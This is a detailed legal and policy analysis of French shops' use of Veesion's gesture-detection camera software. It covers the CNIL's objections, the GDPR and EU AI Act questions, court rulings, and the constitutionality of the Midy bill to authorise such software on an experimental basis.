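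Article 23 of the GDPR lets a national law restrict the right to object if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Shops, Veesion and the CNIL can't create that exception themselves. Bekhat therefore said that France would need a law with strong safeguards that allowed shops to set the right aside. The CNIL says Parliament has to make this decision, but has not said that Parliament must refuse.

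The CNIL treats other uses of camera software differently, which helps to show what troubles it about this one:

| Use | The CNIL's position |
|---|---|
| Detecting theft across a whole shop | Unlawful without a specific law |
| Analysing customers at self-service tills | Subject to rules that the CNIL restated in May 2025 |
| Checking the age of tobacconists' customers | Neither necessary nor proportionate |
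| Purely statistical analysis in public places | Exempt from the general prohibition |
| Detecting illegally parked cars in the street | Prohibited |

The statistical exception comes from the CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo par l'État* (2024). Counting passers-by does not lead anyone to follow a particular person to the exit. The till and the aisle are probably treated differently because customers have a choice at the till. A customer who dislikes the camera at a self-service till can queue for a cashier, and the camera covers only a small area, but customers cannot avoid the aisles that stock what they want to buy.

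### Would a button at the door solve the problem?

In its March 2022 submission, Veesion quoted a draft in which the CNIL said that the available ways of objecting too often placed a heavy or even unrealistic burden on people. The company replied that a right to object was entirely feasible, and suggested a QR code that would turn off the camera anonymously or an automatic button at the shop entrance.

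These ideas are hard to reconcile with the rest of Veesion's case. A shop camera usually films several people at once. If one customer's QR code turns off the analysis for everyone in view, a thief can disable the system with a phone. If it turns off the analysis for that customer alone, the software has to recognise the same person in front of every camera, but Veesion says its product doesn't track people from one camera to the next. A company could probably build a system that follows only the customers who object, but that system would track the people who had asked for less surveillance. Even Midy accepts that a right to object would hardly work in a shop.

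Veesion could make a better argument from Article 21, which lets a shop refuse a customer's objection if it has compelling grounds. A shop that loses a lot of money to theft could claim such grounds. But it would have to show that its need outweighed the customer's interests, and the CNIL has already said it was not convinced that the benefit of Veesion's product justified the false alerts. The shop would also have to judge each objection individually, which is not realistic at the door of a busy supermarket.

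Veesion also argued in 2022 that its software serves the same purpose as the cameras already in the shop. This is true, but it answers only part of the objection, because the law also considers how intrusive a measure is. A guard who searches every bag is much more intrusive than one who stands by the door, so the law treats them differently even though they have the same purpose.

### What the Conseil d'État has decided

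The clearest judgment concerns software that the city of Nice wanted to use with its street cameras to detect vehicles parked illegally outside schools and alert the municipal police. The CNIL said in May 2025 that current law did not permit this, and the city asked the Conseil d'État to annul that opinion.

The Conseil d'État rejected the city's case on 30 January 2026, two days after the committee adopted Midy's bill. In *Commune de Nice* (2026), the judges held that Article L. 251-2 of the internal security code allows cameras but cannot be read as authorising systematic automatic analysis of their images, which it does not mention. They found no other provision that authorised it. This was a final judgment on the legality of the CNIL's opinion.

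The ruling is about public streets, so it does not directly bind supermarkets. But its reasoning applies well to them, because the same Article L. 251-2 authorises both street and shop cameras and does not mention analysing the images from either. The facts in Nice were also more favourable to the software, which looked for badly parked vehicles outside schools during opening hours, while Veesion's software looks at what people do with their hands.

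A lawyer for a shop could still distinguish the two cases. A city exercises public power and generally needs a legal text to do so, while a private business can rely on its legitimate interests under the GDPR. The judges also referred to images collected in "espaces publics" (public spaces), and a shop is a private place open to the public. This is probably the best legal argument left to Veesion, but it would bring the case back to the right to object, where the company's position is weakest.

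La Quadrature du Net cites an earlier decision about the shop software itself, number 495153 of 21 June 2024, as a ruling that declared the software illegal. It was almost certainly an urgent order and not a final judgment, because it probably came only a few weeks after the case reached the court, while Nice waited more than six months for its judgment. The filing date can be estimated from the case numbers. The Nice case, filed on 18 July 2025, has a number about 11,200 higher, and the Conseil d'État registers roughly 10,000 cases a year.

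The distinction matters because a judge who hears an urgent application makes only a provisional ruling. The judge can normally suspend an administrative decision only if the matter is urgent and there is serious doubt about the decision's legality. The judge can therefore reject an application for lack of urgency alone, without assessing legality. If that happened in June 2024, the CNIL won but the court did not declare the software illegal. If the judge also found no serious doubt about the CNIL's position, La Quadrature du Net's description is more accurate, though still too strong for a provisional ruling.

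A different result in a full hearing seems unlikely, because the Conseil d'État confirmed the CNIL's position in 78 of the 80 cases it decided in 2025. That rate somewhat overstates the CNIL's chances here, since most of the new cases that year came from people who wanted it to reopen a complaint, and those are probably easier for it to win than a dispute about a new technology.

### What the CNIL told Veesion

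The dispute behind the 2024 decision is harder to reconstruct. The CNIL investigated Veesion and concluded that its product did not comply with the GDPR, but deputies describe the outcome differently. Chatelain told the committee that the CNIL had singled out the company for not complying, while Latombe said the CNIL had called Veesion to order. In *Amendement N° 7*, Chatelain, Regol and colleagues (2026) wrote of a "mise en garde" (warning).

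In the CNIL's vocabulary, a "rappel à l'ordre" (reprimand) is a formal sanction, and a "mise en demeure" is an order to comply by a deadline. A letter that explains the law is neither. Latombe was probably speaking loosely, and none of the deputies gave a date, a deadline or a list of changes Veesion had to make. No public copy of the CNIL's demand is known.

On 12 June 2025, the investigative news site Mediapart described Veesion as a prosperous start-up in the CNIL's sights. La Quadrature du Net cites the article as evidence that the CNIL had declared the software illegal. That claim is consistent with what Bekhat said publicly four months later, but it doesn't show that the CNIL had ordered Veesion to stop selling in France. The company's continued growth suggests either that the CNIL had given no such order or that the order had little effect.

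Amendment 7 would have removed any doubt by adding a ban on algorithmic processing of images from shop cameras to the internal security code. Chatelain and her colleagues said this would only make existing law explicit. The Assembly rejected the amendment, but that vote did not make the software lawful, because rejecting an explicit ban does not authorise the software.

### Is the way you move biometric data?

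Veesion says it processes no biometric data, but Martin told the committee that anyone who films bodies or postures is analysing biometric data. La Quadrature du Net takes a similar view and described the Olympic law as legalising biometric surveillance.

Under the GDPR, data count as biometric only if they result from specific technical processing, relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely, unless an exception applies.

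Software that turns a customer into a stick figure and scores the movement of a wrist clearly meets the first two conditions, but it is less clear whether it meets the third. A second or two of someone reaching into a coat will rarely be enough to identify them. But researchers have built systems that recognise people by their walk, so a longer sequence of body positions might allow identification, even if nobody uses it that way.

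Martin's statement describes the GDPR too broadly. If filming a body were enough to produce biometric data, every ordinary shop camera would be processing it. Under the regulation's preamble, even photographs of faces count as biometric data only when a specific technical process uses them to identify or authenticate someone. Her argument is stronger if she means that posture data could identify people. Even then, Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone, and the purpose of gesture detection is to find thefts.

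Veesion therefore has the stronger argument, provided that its software works as the company describes. The answer would change if the software compared a customer's walk or build with earlier footage to spot someone who had stolen before. A guard remembering a face from a clip doesn't make the clip biometric data, because remembering is not technical processing.

Winning this point helps Veesion less than its publicity might suggest. The software avoids the strict rules of Article 9, but it still processes personal data. The CNIL's case rests on the lack of a law authorising the software and on the right to object, neither of which depends on the data being biometric. Article 10, which restricts the processing of data about criminal offences, may also be a problem. Whether it covers a ten-second clip of a suspected theft is debatable, but the label "suspicious gesture" doesn't help the shop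 argue that it doesn't.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses. It has applied in stages since 2 February 2025. Neither the CNIL nor Veesion is known to have published a classification of gesture-detection software under the Act, so the software's risk category has to be worked out from the Act's text.

The outright bans don't seem to apply. One covers systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, but Veesion's software reacts to something the customer has just done.

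It is less clear whether the software falls into the high-risk category, which includes emotion recognition. The Act defines this as inferring a person's emotions *or intentions* from biometric data. Its definition of biometric data omits the GDPR's condition about unique identification, so body movements could qualify more easily. A critic could argue that software which flags a hand going into a coat is inferring an intention to steal. But the Act's preamble excludes the mere detection of obvious gestures and movements unless the system uses them to infer emotions. A product that reports a "suspicious gesture close to the body" and leaves the guard to interpret it probably falls within that exclusion.

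The Act also classes systems as high-risk if employers use them to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour and performance. A shop that used alerts only to catch customers would have a good argument that this does not apply, but it might not if a manager also used them to check on staff.

| Possible classification | Does it fit? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | Apparently not | None |
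| High-risk, as emotion recognition | Arguable, but probably not | Risk controls, human oversight and, in general, notice to the people filmed |
| High-risk, as monitoring of workers | Only if the shop uses it on staff | The same controls, and notice to employees |
| Outside both categories | Most likely, for customers | Few duties under this Act |

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most high-risk duties of this kind were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, possibly until December 2027. It also proposed softening a duty that had applied since February 2025, which requires both vendors and users to make sure their staff understand the AI systems they work with. A shop would need to check the amended text before relying on either date. The postponement makes little difference to software outside the high-risk category.

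Classifying the software as low-risk under the AI Act would not make it legal in France. The city of Nice argued that its parking software was not high-risk under the Act, but the Conseil d'État held that the city still could not use it without authorisation in national law. The Act may matter more for enforcement. According to its annual report, the CNIL is due to check for banned systems and supervise many high-risk ones, including those used in biometrics and employment, once Parliament confirms these roles.

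### Do shops have to tell customers?

The GDPR requires anyone who collects personal data to tell the people concerned. Euronews reported that shops need not inform customers, but this is true only in the sense that no rule specifically mentions this technology.

Under Article 13 of the GDPR, a shop must tell customers, among other things, who is responsible for processing their data, the purpose and legal basis of the processing, who receives the data, how long the shop keeps them, and what rights customers have. The shop can post a short notice with the main points and details of where to find the rest.

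The notice must name a legal basis for using the software, and according to the CNIL the shop doesn't have a valid one. A shop that posts an honest notice is therefore disclosing a practice that the regulator considers unlawful, and La Quadrature du Net encourages its readers to complain to the CNIL if they see one. A shop that posts no notice attracts fewer complaints but commits a second breach, so the shops with notices may well be the ones trying hardest to follow the rules.

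### Who is liable, the shop or the vendor?

Under the GDPR, the "controller" decides why and how to process personal data, and a "processor" processes the data on the controller's behalf. A supermarket that buys the software to reduce theft, chooses the cameras and decides which gestures to flag is normally the controller. It must have a legal basis, inform customers and, because this kind of processing is risky, assess the impact on people's rights beforehand.

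Veesion would usually be the processor, which must keep the data secure, follow the shop's instructions and delete the data when the contract ends. The CNIL fined companies in 2025 for failing to meet these obligations. In June of that year, it also reminded businesses that their roles depend on who actually decides what, not on what the contract says.

A processor that reuses data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. This could apply to Veesion if it uses shop footage to improve its product. Chatelain told the committee that Veesion's website promised to use the data only to provide the service. She also cited a France Info investigation which found that annotators in Madagascar worked with videos from supermarkets. Veesion could argue that training is part of the service, but shopkeepers did not necessarily decide to send their footage to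 Madagascar. If the clips show identifiable customers, sending them there also requires the GDPR's safeguards for transfers outside Europe.

Midy says the analysis stays on the shop's own system, but according to Chatelain, Veesion's website describes automatic processing on Veesion's servers. The CNIL could settle this with an inspection, and the answer would affect how liability is divided between the shop and Veesion.

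The CNIL can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover under its ordinary procedure. It also has a simplified procedure for straightforward cases, in which one person decides and the fine cannot exceed €20,000. A €20,000 fine would cancel out five years of the savings Gharbi estimates for her pharmacy. A customer harmed by unlawful processing can also claim compensation in court.

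No French shop is known to have been sanctioned for using gesture-detection software. The CNIL's published account of its 2025 sanctions describes no such case. However, the CNIL made only ten of that year's 83 sanctions public, so a small fine against a local supermarket could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Six towns and a department store

During inspections, the CNIL found towns using software to detect illegal parking and cars driving the wrong way. In December 2024, it announced that it had put several municipalities on notice, six of them for these uses, according to Midy's report. Such a notice carries no fine.

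It took almost three years to settle the legality of one piece of software in Nice. The CNIL inspected the city's offices in April 2023. In November 2024, it issued a notice requiring the city to hand over an impact assessment and ask for an opinion. The opinion followed in May 2025 and the court's judgment in January 2026.

The CNIL dealt more severely with the Paris department store La Samaritaine. After a rise in thefts from its stockrooms, the store installed cameras in August 2023 that were disguised as smoke detectors and recorded sound. Employees discovered them, and the store took them down in September. The CNIL learned of the cameras from a press article that November, received a complaint soon afterwards, and began investigating within days. It fined the store €100,000 in September 2025 (CNIL, *Hidden cameras*, 2025).

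La Samaritaine had a real theft problem, and the CNIL accepted that an employer may hide cameras temporarily in exceptional circumstances. But the store hid its cameras without the necessary safeguards. It did no analysis beforehand, left the cameras out of its records, and told its data protection officer only weeks later. Microphones also picked up private conversations between employees.

The comparison offers little reassurance to shops that use gesture-detection software. La Samaritaine paid €100,000 for a measure that it might have been able to carry out lawfully with better preparation. According to the CNIL, no preparation would let a shop run gesture detection across its aisles under current law. But hidden microphones are a more obvious wrong than software that some shops announce at the door. La Samaritaine's employees could also tell the CNIL what had happened, whereas customers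 seldom know that the software has flagged them.

### Why shops carry on

The documented reasons for using the software are commercial. Shopkeepers such as Judson and Gharbi say it saves them money, and it uses cameras that most shops already have. No French shopkeeper is known to have explained publicly why they use it despite the CNIL's position.

The rest is conjecture, though some of it is quite likely. Many owners may not know about the problem. They have a prefect's authorisation for their cameras, a vendor that says its product complies with the GDPR, and news reports describing a legal grey area. A pharmacist can't be expected to read the CNIL's 2022 position before signing up for a €200 subscription, although ignorance would not be a defence.

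Others may know and consider the risk worth taking. The CNIL carried out 165 on-site inspections in 2025, across every kind of organisation in the country. At that rate, it would need 12 to 18 years to visit 2,000 to 3,000 shops with this software, even if it inspected nothing else. If one user in a hundred received the maximum simplified fine each year, the average cost per shop would be €200 a year, the same as a month of Gharbi's subscription. No fines are known, so the actual risk has probably been lower.

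The CNIL could change this calculation without visiting thousands of shops. Most users would hear of an order against Veesion, or of one well-publicised fine against a supermarket, through the press or their trade bodies. It is unclear why the CNIL has not done this. It has 303 staff and received a record 20,150 complaints in 2025. It may also have preferred to wait while Parliament considered whether to legalise the practice, or it may have taken steps against Veesion that it has not made public.

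Some shopkeepers may also have been encouraged by the prospect of a new law. The Assembly voted in February 2026 to allow the software, and an owner who heard this could reasonably have thought that the remaining steps were a formality. Shops that installed it after the vote are still waiting for the authorisation, and a new law would not automatically excuse earlier use.

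## What would Parliament's bill allow, and would it be constitutional?

Midy's bill would let shops use gesture-detection software with the prefect's permission, but only to prevent theft and only until 31 December 2027. The Assembly passed it at first reading in February 2026, but it is not yet law because the Senate must also pass it. If senators changed the bill, it would go back to the Assembly. Opponents could ask the Constitutional Council to review the final version before the President signed it.

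### From a permanent right to a short experiment

Midy's first version of the bill was much simpler and gave shops more freedom. *Rapport sur la proposition de loi visant à améliorer la protection* (Midy, 2026) explains that this version would have added a permanent article to the internal security code. Any shop or shopping centre at particular risk of assault or theft could have analysed its camera images automatically, as long as the use was legitimate and proportionate. The text did not specify live images, so shops could also have searched their recordings. It would also have let public authorities restrict customers' rights to see, correct or object to the use of their data.

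Philippe Gosselin, a conservative deputy and former CNIL commissioner, told the law committee that this version would not have got past the Constitutional Council. Midy accepted the criticism, and on 28 January 2026 the committee adopted seven amendments from him and de Maistre that replaced almost the whole text with safeguards from the 2023 Olympic law. The chamber then narrowed the text further. The last column of the table follows the authoritative wording in the Sénat's *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l’utilisation par les commerçants d’outils d’analyse* (2026).

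| | Original bill | Committee, 28 January 2026 | Adopted text, 16 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Permanent | Until 31 December 2031 | Until 31 December 2027 |
| Purpose | Safety of people and property | Preventing theft | Preventing theft |
| Places | Shops and shopping centres exposed to assault or theft | Any place open to the public and exposed to assault or theft | Retail shops, supermarkets and shopping centres exposed to theft |
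| Images | Live or recorded | Live only | Live only |
| Prefect's permission for the software | Not required | Required, for up to five years | Required, until the end of the experiment at the latest |
| Evaluation | None | By 31 December 2029 | By 30 September 2027 |

The committee's version was stricter than the original in most respects, but it was wider in covering "any place open to the public", which could have included a cinema or a hairdresser's. The chamber excluded such places on 2 February. The same evening it voted 65 to 17 for the earlier end date, which Boudié had proposed so that the shop experiment would end at the same time as a police experiment planned for the 2030 Winter Games.

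The bill's title also changed, from a bill "to improve the protection of shopkeepers through digital tools" to one regulating shopkeepers' use of "automatic video analysis tools" against theft. Saulignac wanted the title to use the established term, "algorithmic video surveillance". Midy replied that addition is an algorithm too, and that as an engineer he preferred the right words.

### Who voted for it

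The Assembly passed the bill by 60 votes to 13, with five abstentions, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral, séances du lundi 16 février 2026* (2026). Only 78 of its 577 members took part. The record has no breakdown by party, but the groups had stated their positions in committee or in the chamber.

| Group | Stated position |
|---|---|
| Ensemble pour la République (President Macron's party) | For |
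| National Rally (far right) | For, though it also wanted the software to detect assaults |
| UDR (right, allied with the National Rally) | Probably for, though it found the text too weak |
| Droite républicaine (conservative) | For, with tighter safeguards |
| Horizons (centre right) | For the aim, with the Olympic safeguards |
| Les Démocrates (centre) | Neither for nor against |
| LIOT (independents) | Doubtful |
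| Socialists, Greens, Communists and La France insoumise | Against |

The bill also had opponents outside the left, including Latombe of Les Démocrates, who said he would personally vote against it. Olivier Fayssat of the UDR supported it without enthusiasm. He complained that the committee had turned a good intention into yet another experiment, and concluded that the text would do no good but probably no harm either. In the final debate, Saulignac told the centrist parties that the far right's determined support should make them hesitate.

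Several deputies objected to the speed. The committee met on a Wednesday and the chamber took up the bill the following Monday. Stéphane Lenormand of LIOT pointed out that there was no impact study, no opinion from the Conseil d'État and no formal opinion from the CNIL. Boudié answered that this is true of every bill a deputy proposes. That is correct as procedure, since only government bills require an impact study, but it also means that Parliament was deciding on a new form of surveillance with less preparation than a government bill would have had.

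### Did Veesion write the bill?

Midy is not known to have replied directly to Latombe's allegation that Veesion inspired or even wrote the bill. In committee he answered Latombe's other points about cost and usefulness. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of 2 February, Chatelain told the chamber that Midy had not denied the influence of companies like Veesion. Midy's next speech defended the software's effectiveness and the bill's proportionality, and did not mention the company. His silence is not an admission, especially since as sponsor he had to answer dozens of points in a few hours, though he could have denied the allegation in one sentence.

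Chatelain told the committee that the bill weakened people's right to object at the request of the Fédération du commerce et de la distribution, which represents large retailers. Bernalicis said that supporters had promoted early adoption in France as a way for French companies to establish themselves in the market, and remarked that Midy was nodding. If he was, Midy was willing to acknowledge the aim of helping French vendors. Saulignac thought the constant rewriting was the result of badly organised or badly advised lobbying, and of Midy copying and pasting in a hurry.

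Veesion plausibly influenced the original bill, but nobody has proved it. Latombe's allegation was about that version, which would have suited Veesion very well. The adopted version is poor evidence that a vendor wrote it, because it adds terms a vendor would be unlikely to choose. It forbids vendors to train their software on shop footage, requires them to obtain a certificate before supplying any shop, and expires at the end of 2027. France requires organisations that lobby Parliament to declare their activities in a public register, and an entry for this bill would be better evidence of influence than matching punctuation in two texts.

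### How a shop would get permission

Before any shop could apply, the government would have to ask the CNIL for a non-binding opinion and then issue a decree. The decree would list the "predetermined events" that the software may detect. Putting a product inside a coat would presumably be one of them, but the bill doesn't specify any gestures. Coulomme objected that nobody could clearly define which behaviour would count as suspicious. The decree would also specify which kinds of shop may use the software and what training staff need before they see alerts, including training on civil liberties.

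The software would then need a certificate of conformity. Midy told the committee that Anssi, the national cybersecurity agency, would issue it, but the adopted text leaves the choice to the decree. The vendor would have to show that:

- its training data are relevant and representative, and allow it to find and prevent bias;
- the software automatically logs every alert;
- a human controls it, with a system for correcting bias and misuse;
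- there is a defined way to stop it at any moment;
- it has gone through a test in conditions like those of real use, with a validation report.

The test could produce the first official figures on how well gesture detection works in French shops, but the bill sets no minimum accuracy, so software with many false alerts could still pass. The authority would have to publish the certificate, but the bill does not require anyone to publish the validation report, which would be much more informative.

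Once a certified product was available, a shopkeeper could apply to the prefect. Every application must include an impact assessment that sets out the expected benefit, the risks and the measures to reduce them. The Assembly rejected an amendment from Sabrina Sebaihi, a Green deputy, that would have required the benefit to be "real, demonstrated and documented". Midy said that demonstrating the benefit was the evaluation committee's job, while Vedrenne, the minister, said that the text already met the demand. Midy's answer fits the wording better, because the assessment only has to set out an expected benefit.

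The bill is unclear about who would write the assessment. One sentence requires it with each application, but a later one refers to an assessment carried out when the decree authorises the software. Attaching a standard document would be easy for a pharmacist, but analysing the risks from scratch might require a consultant, who could cost more than a year's subscription.

The prefect could give permission only if the use was proportionate to the aim of preventing theft. The prefect would have to give reasons for the decision and publish it. The decision would state who is responsible for the software, what area it covers, how customers learn about it and their rights, and when the permission ends.

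Between 2,000 and 3,000 shops are now thought to use the software. If they all applied, France's 101 departments would receive an average of 20 to 30 applications each, which prefects could probably examine properly. If a tenth of the country's 300,000 shops applied, the average would be about 300, and prefects might soon publish the same standard paragraph of reasons for each decision.

The bill requires a shop to be "particularly exposed" to theft, but this may exclude very few applicants. The law on ordinary cameras already requires particular exposure to assault or theft, so a prefect has accepted that every shop with authorised cameras meets a similar condition. The bill sets no threshold, such as a level of recorded losses, to distinguish a supermarket with a serious theft problem from one with an ordinary amount of theft.

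### The limits, and what they leave open

The adopted text puts these limits on a shop that has permission:

| Limit | What it means in a shop |
|---|---|
| Theft only | No alerts about assaults or medical emergencies |
| Live images only | Staff cannot run the software on last week's recordings |
| Notice to the public | The shop must tell customers beforehand |
| No biometric data or facial recognition | The software cannot identify a known thief |
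| No automatic links to other data | It cannot match a customer with a loyalty card or a list of suspects |
| Alerts only | An alert alone cannot justify a decision about a person or a prosecution |
| No training on shop images | The vendor cannot use the footage to improve its product |
| Register of follow-up | The shop records what happened after alerts and who had access to them |

The CNIL would supervise the experiment with its existing powers and receive information about it once a year. The bill creates no new fine for a shop that breaks the rules. It also contains no transitional arrangement for shops that already have the software, so they would have to apply like any other shop and could not lawfully use it while they waited.

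When Saulignac proposed strict limits on storing data, Midy told the chamber on 16 February that the bill already prohibited the software from storing images. The adopted text contains no explicit prohibition. A lawyer could infer one from the requirements that the software work in real time and produce only alerts. But the bill also requires an automatic log of alerts, without specifying whether the log may contain video.

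Saulignac's amendments would have required shops to store and process the data in-house, and to delete it after 48 hours, or 72 if there had been an incident. Vedrenne opposed the in-house rule because the law had never imposed it on ordinary cameras or on the Olympic experiment. The Assembly rejected both amendments. Without them, the bill would not clearly stop a shop from sending clips to a guard's phone through Telegram, as the Bordeaux supermarket did, although the GDPR's general security rules would still apply.

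The ban on training would stop Veesion from using rated alerts from authorised French cameras to improve its system. Veesion could still train the system on footage from its customers abroad or on staged thefts. The bill does not specify whether a vendor may keep using a model already trained on footage of French shoppers. A literal reading would probably allow it, since the shop would not be supplying new training data.

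The right to object is a more serious gap. A main reason the CNIL says shops need a law is to set this right aside. Midy's original bill had a clause on restricting the right, but the committee replaced it. The adopted text says that the GDPR governs the software and mentions no exception. Lenormand asked the chamber what had become of the right to object. Midy told the bill's critics that customers would see a notice and could go to another shop.

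That may be a reasonable policy, but a notice does not cancel a right under European law. The decree might add an exception, and a court might accept it, but a customer could argue that Parliament had to create the exception itself, with specific safeguards. If the customer won, shops would have completed the whole procedure and still lack a sound legal basis. The Senate could avoid this risk by writing the exception and its safeguards into the bill in one clear clause.

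### The Senate and the RIPOST law

The Senate registered the bill on 16 February, the day of the Assembly's vote, and sent it to its law committee. With no debate scheduled, Midy and his allies tried in July to add the measure to RIPOST, the government's security bill. The Assembly agreed, but the joint committee of seven deputies and seven senators that negotiates a common text removed it, for reasons that are not known.

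The attempt also carried a legal risk, because the Constitutional Council strikes down amendments that have too little connection to the bill they are attached to. In 2025 it struck down an extension of the Olympic experiment to March 2027, which Parliament had added to a law on transport security. Midy's report says the experiment ended on 31 March 2025, though some deputies still spoke in early 2026 as if the extension were in force. The shop measure would have had a better chance of surviving review in RIPOST, which had its own article on algorithmic video surveillance.

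That article, number 50, is now law, and it concerns the police and other public services. According to La Quadrature du Net, it extends their experiment to 2030. The earlier rules let them use the software at particular events, such as concerts and football matches. The new ones also cover the surroundings of buildings and places open to the public that are exposed to terrorism or serious violence, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. An authorisation can last three months, and the prefect can renew it for as long as the threat continues.

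A minister will decide which buildings qualify. A large shopping centre might qualify, and software could then analyse images from the street outside to detect terrorism or serious violence. Nothing in Article 50 allows a supermarket to use such software to look for shoplifters.

Boudié chose December 2027 as the shop bill's end date to match the police experiment, but RIPOST has since extended that experiment to 2030. The Senate could extend the shop experiment to 2030 too, and the short time for evaluation is a practical reason to do so. The government took 101 days to issue the decree for the Olympic law of 19 May 2023. If the shop bill became law on 1 March 2027 and its decree took as long, the decree would appear on 10 June. Vendors would then need certificates and shops would need permits, so the evaluators would have less than four months of data, and possibly none, before the evaluation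 is due on 30 September.

Rancoule foresaw this in February 2026 and proposed 2029 instead, because nobody knew when the Senate would examine the bill or how long the decrees would take. His amendment lapsed when the Assembly adopted Boudié's date. The bill also gives the evaluation to the committee that assessed the Olympic experiment, but La Quadrature du Net questions whether that committee will continue.

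In September 2026 the group described the bill as stalled. No later vote or debate in the Senate is known, so as of December 2026 the bill is still waiting for its first reading there. The government supported the bill in the Assembly and could ask the Senate to put it on the agenda, but there is no sign that it has done so.

### What the Constitutional Council accepted for the Olympics

The shop bill copies much of its structure from Article 10 of the Olympic law. That article allowed software to analyse images from cameras at large sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, and in the transport serving those events. Only the police, the gendarmerie, fire and rescue services, municipal police and the security services of SNCF and RATP could act on the alerts. Staff needed training, and the prefect could authorise the software for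 up to a month at a time.

In decision 2023-850 DC of 17 May 2023, the Constitutional Council held that this did not violate the right to privacy. Midy's report lists the safeguards on which it relied, and they can be set against the bill that the Assembly adopted:

| Safeguard in the Olympic law | The shop bill |
|---|---|
| The aim is to prevent breaches of public order | The aim is to prevent theft |
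| Only events with a particular risk of serious breaches of public order, and not risks to property | Theft is the only risk covered |
| The prefect must find the use proportionate | The same |
| Permission lasts a month at most, and the prefect can end it at once | Permission can last until the experiment ends, and the bill gives the prefect no express power to withdraw it |
| The public receives notice | The same |
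| A decree fixes the events to detect | The same |
| No biometric data or facial recognition | The same |
| Humans remain in control | The same |

The bill copies most of the safeguards, but it drops or loosens the limits on the aim of the surveillance, how serious the threat must be and how long permission can last. The safeguards it keeps do not make up for this, because even a well-supervised system can be disproportionate to a minor problem.

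Firmin Le Bodo of Horizons, who supports the technology, said in committee that she doubted Parliament could authorise the software solely to protect goods. Five days later she told the chamber that the committee had guaranteed the bill's constitutionality by adopting the Olympic framework. But the rewritten bill dealt only with theft. The committee had removed assaults, the purpose in the original bill closest to the one that the Council had accepted.

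### Is preventing theft enough?

Midy conceded to the chamber that preventing theft is not the same kind of aim as protecting people at the Olympics. He argues that the shop software is still proportionate to its more modest aim because it is less intrusive. The Olympic software monitored public space, whereas customers can avoid a private shop, and the shop software would send live alerts without keeping images.

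Older case law gives him some support. In January 1995 the Council accepted that Parliament could let public authorities approve cameras in places open to the public, if the law protected individual freedoms. Shops have used cameras against theft on that basis ever since. Protecting property can therefore justify some surveillance. In 2023 the Council upheld the law on the Olympic experiment partly because it excluded risks to property, but that does not prove the Council would reject every law that includes them.

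The private-space argument is weaker than it sounds, because the security code treats even privately owned shops as places open to the public, and customers keep their right to privacy inside. The promise that the software keeps no images would carry more weight if the bill stated it. The 1995 decision was about cameras. If the Council agrees with the CNIL that automatic analysis changes their nature, permission to film for theft prevention does not imply permission to analyse the footage automatically.

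Opponents also say that the experiment amounts to a general authorisation. Latombe made this objection to the committee's version, which would have run for four years or more across the whole country, and Lenormand called it a generalisation in advance. The new end date deals with the duration, but the bill still sets no geographical limit. Boudié's amendment to confine the experiment to certain areas is not among the changes marked in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l’utilisation par les commerçants d’outils d’analyse* (2026), the provisional copy of the adopted text.

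A nationwide experiment can be constitutional, because Article 37-1 of the Constitution requires experimental laws to be limited in purpose and duration, but not in area. The bill's geographical scope matters more to whether it is proportionate. The Olympic law allowed the software only in places and on dates with an unusual danger. Under the shop bill, nearly any shop with authorised cameras could apply, and the software could analyse its customers every day until the end of 2027.

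Saulignac expected the Council to ask whether the software was necessary as well as proportionate. That makes the weak evidence about its effect on theft a legal problem, because Parliament would be defending an intrusion on millions of shopping trips with a benefit described in its own bill as "expected". The Council may allow Parliament some latitude because an experiment is one way to obtain the missing evidence. The experiment would be easier to justify if it covered a few hundred shops with documented losses than if it covered every shop that a prefect is willing to approve.

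### What the RIPOST decision adds

The Council's latest decision on a law of this kind, 2026-915 DC, upheld nearly all of RIPOST in August 2026. It did not decide whether shops may use gesture detection, because the joint committee had already removed that measure. But Article 50, which allows longer authorisations and covers permanently exposed buildings, did take effect. This slightly strengthens Midy's case, since a one-month limit is evidently not essential in practice and an experiment can go beyond isolated events.

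How much Article 50 helps the case for the shop bill depends on whether the Constitutional Council examined it in detail. When the Council reviews a law before promulgation, it concentrates on the provisions that applicants challenge and any others it chooses to raise, so an article can survive without being specifically endorsed. Even a full endorsement would not resolve the main difficulty, which is that the shop bill drops the requirement of a risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. Parliament kept that requirement in Article 50 while relaxing the limits on time and place.

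The opponents therefore have the stronger constitutional argument, though the result is not certain. To uphold Midy's bill, the Council would have to accept a weaker justification than in 2023, for surveillance that customers would encounter far more often. The Council could strike the bill down or uphold it with a binding interpretation, for example that prefects may authorise only shops with proven and serious losses, and must withdraw permission when the losses fall. The Senate could improve the bill's chances by writing those conditions into it first.

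If the Assembly and the Senate agree on a text, the Constitutional Council will almost certainly review it. Sixty deputies or sixty senators can request a review, and Saulignac has said that the case will go to the Council. The Council's approval would not end the litigation, because it does not normally check French laws against the GDPR. A customer could still go to the ordinary courts over the right to object, which remains unresolved.
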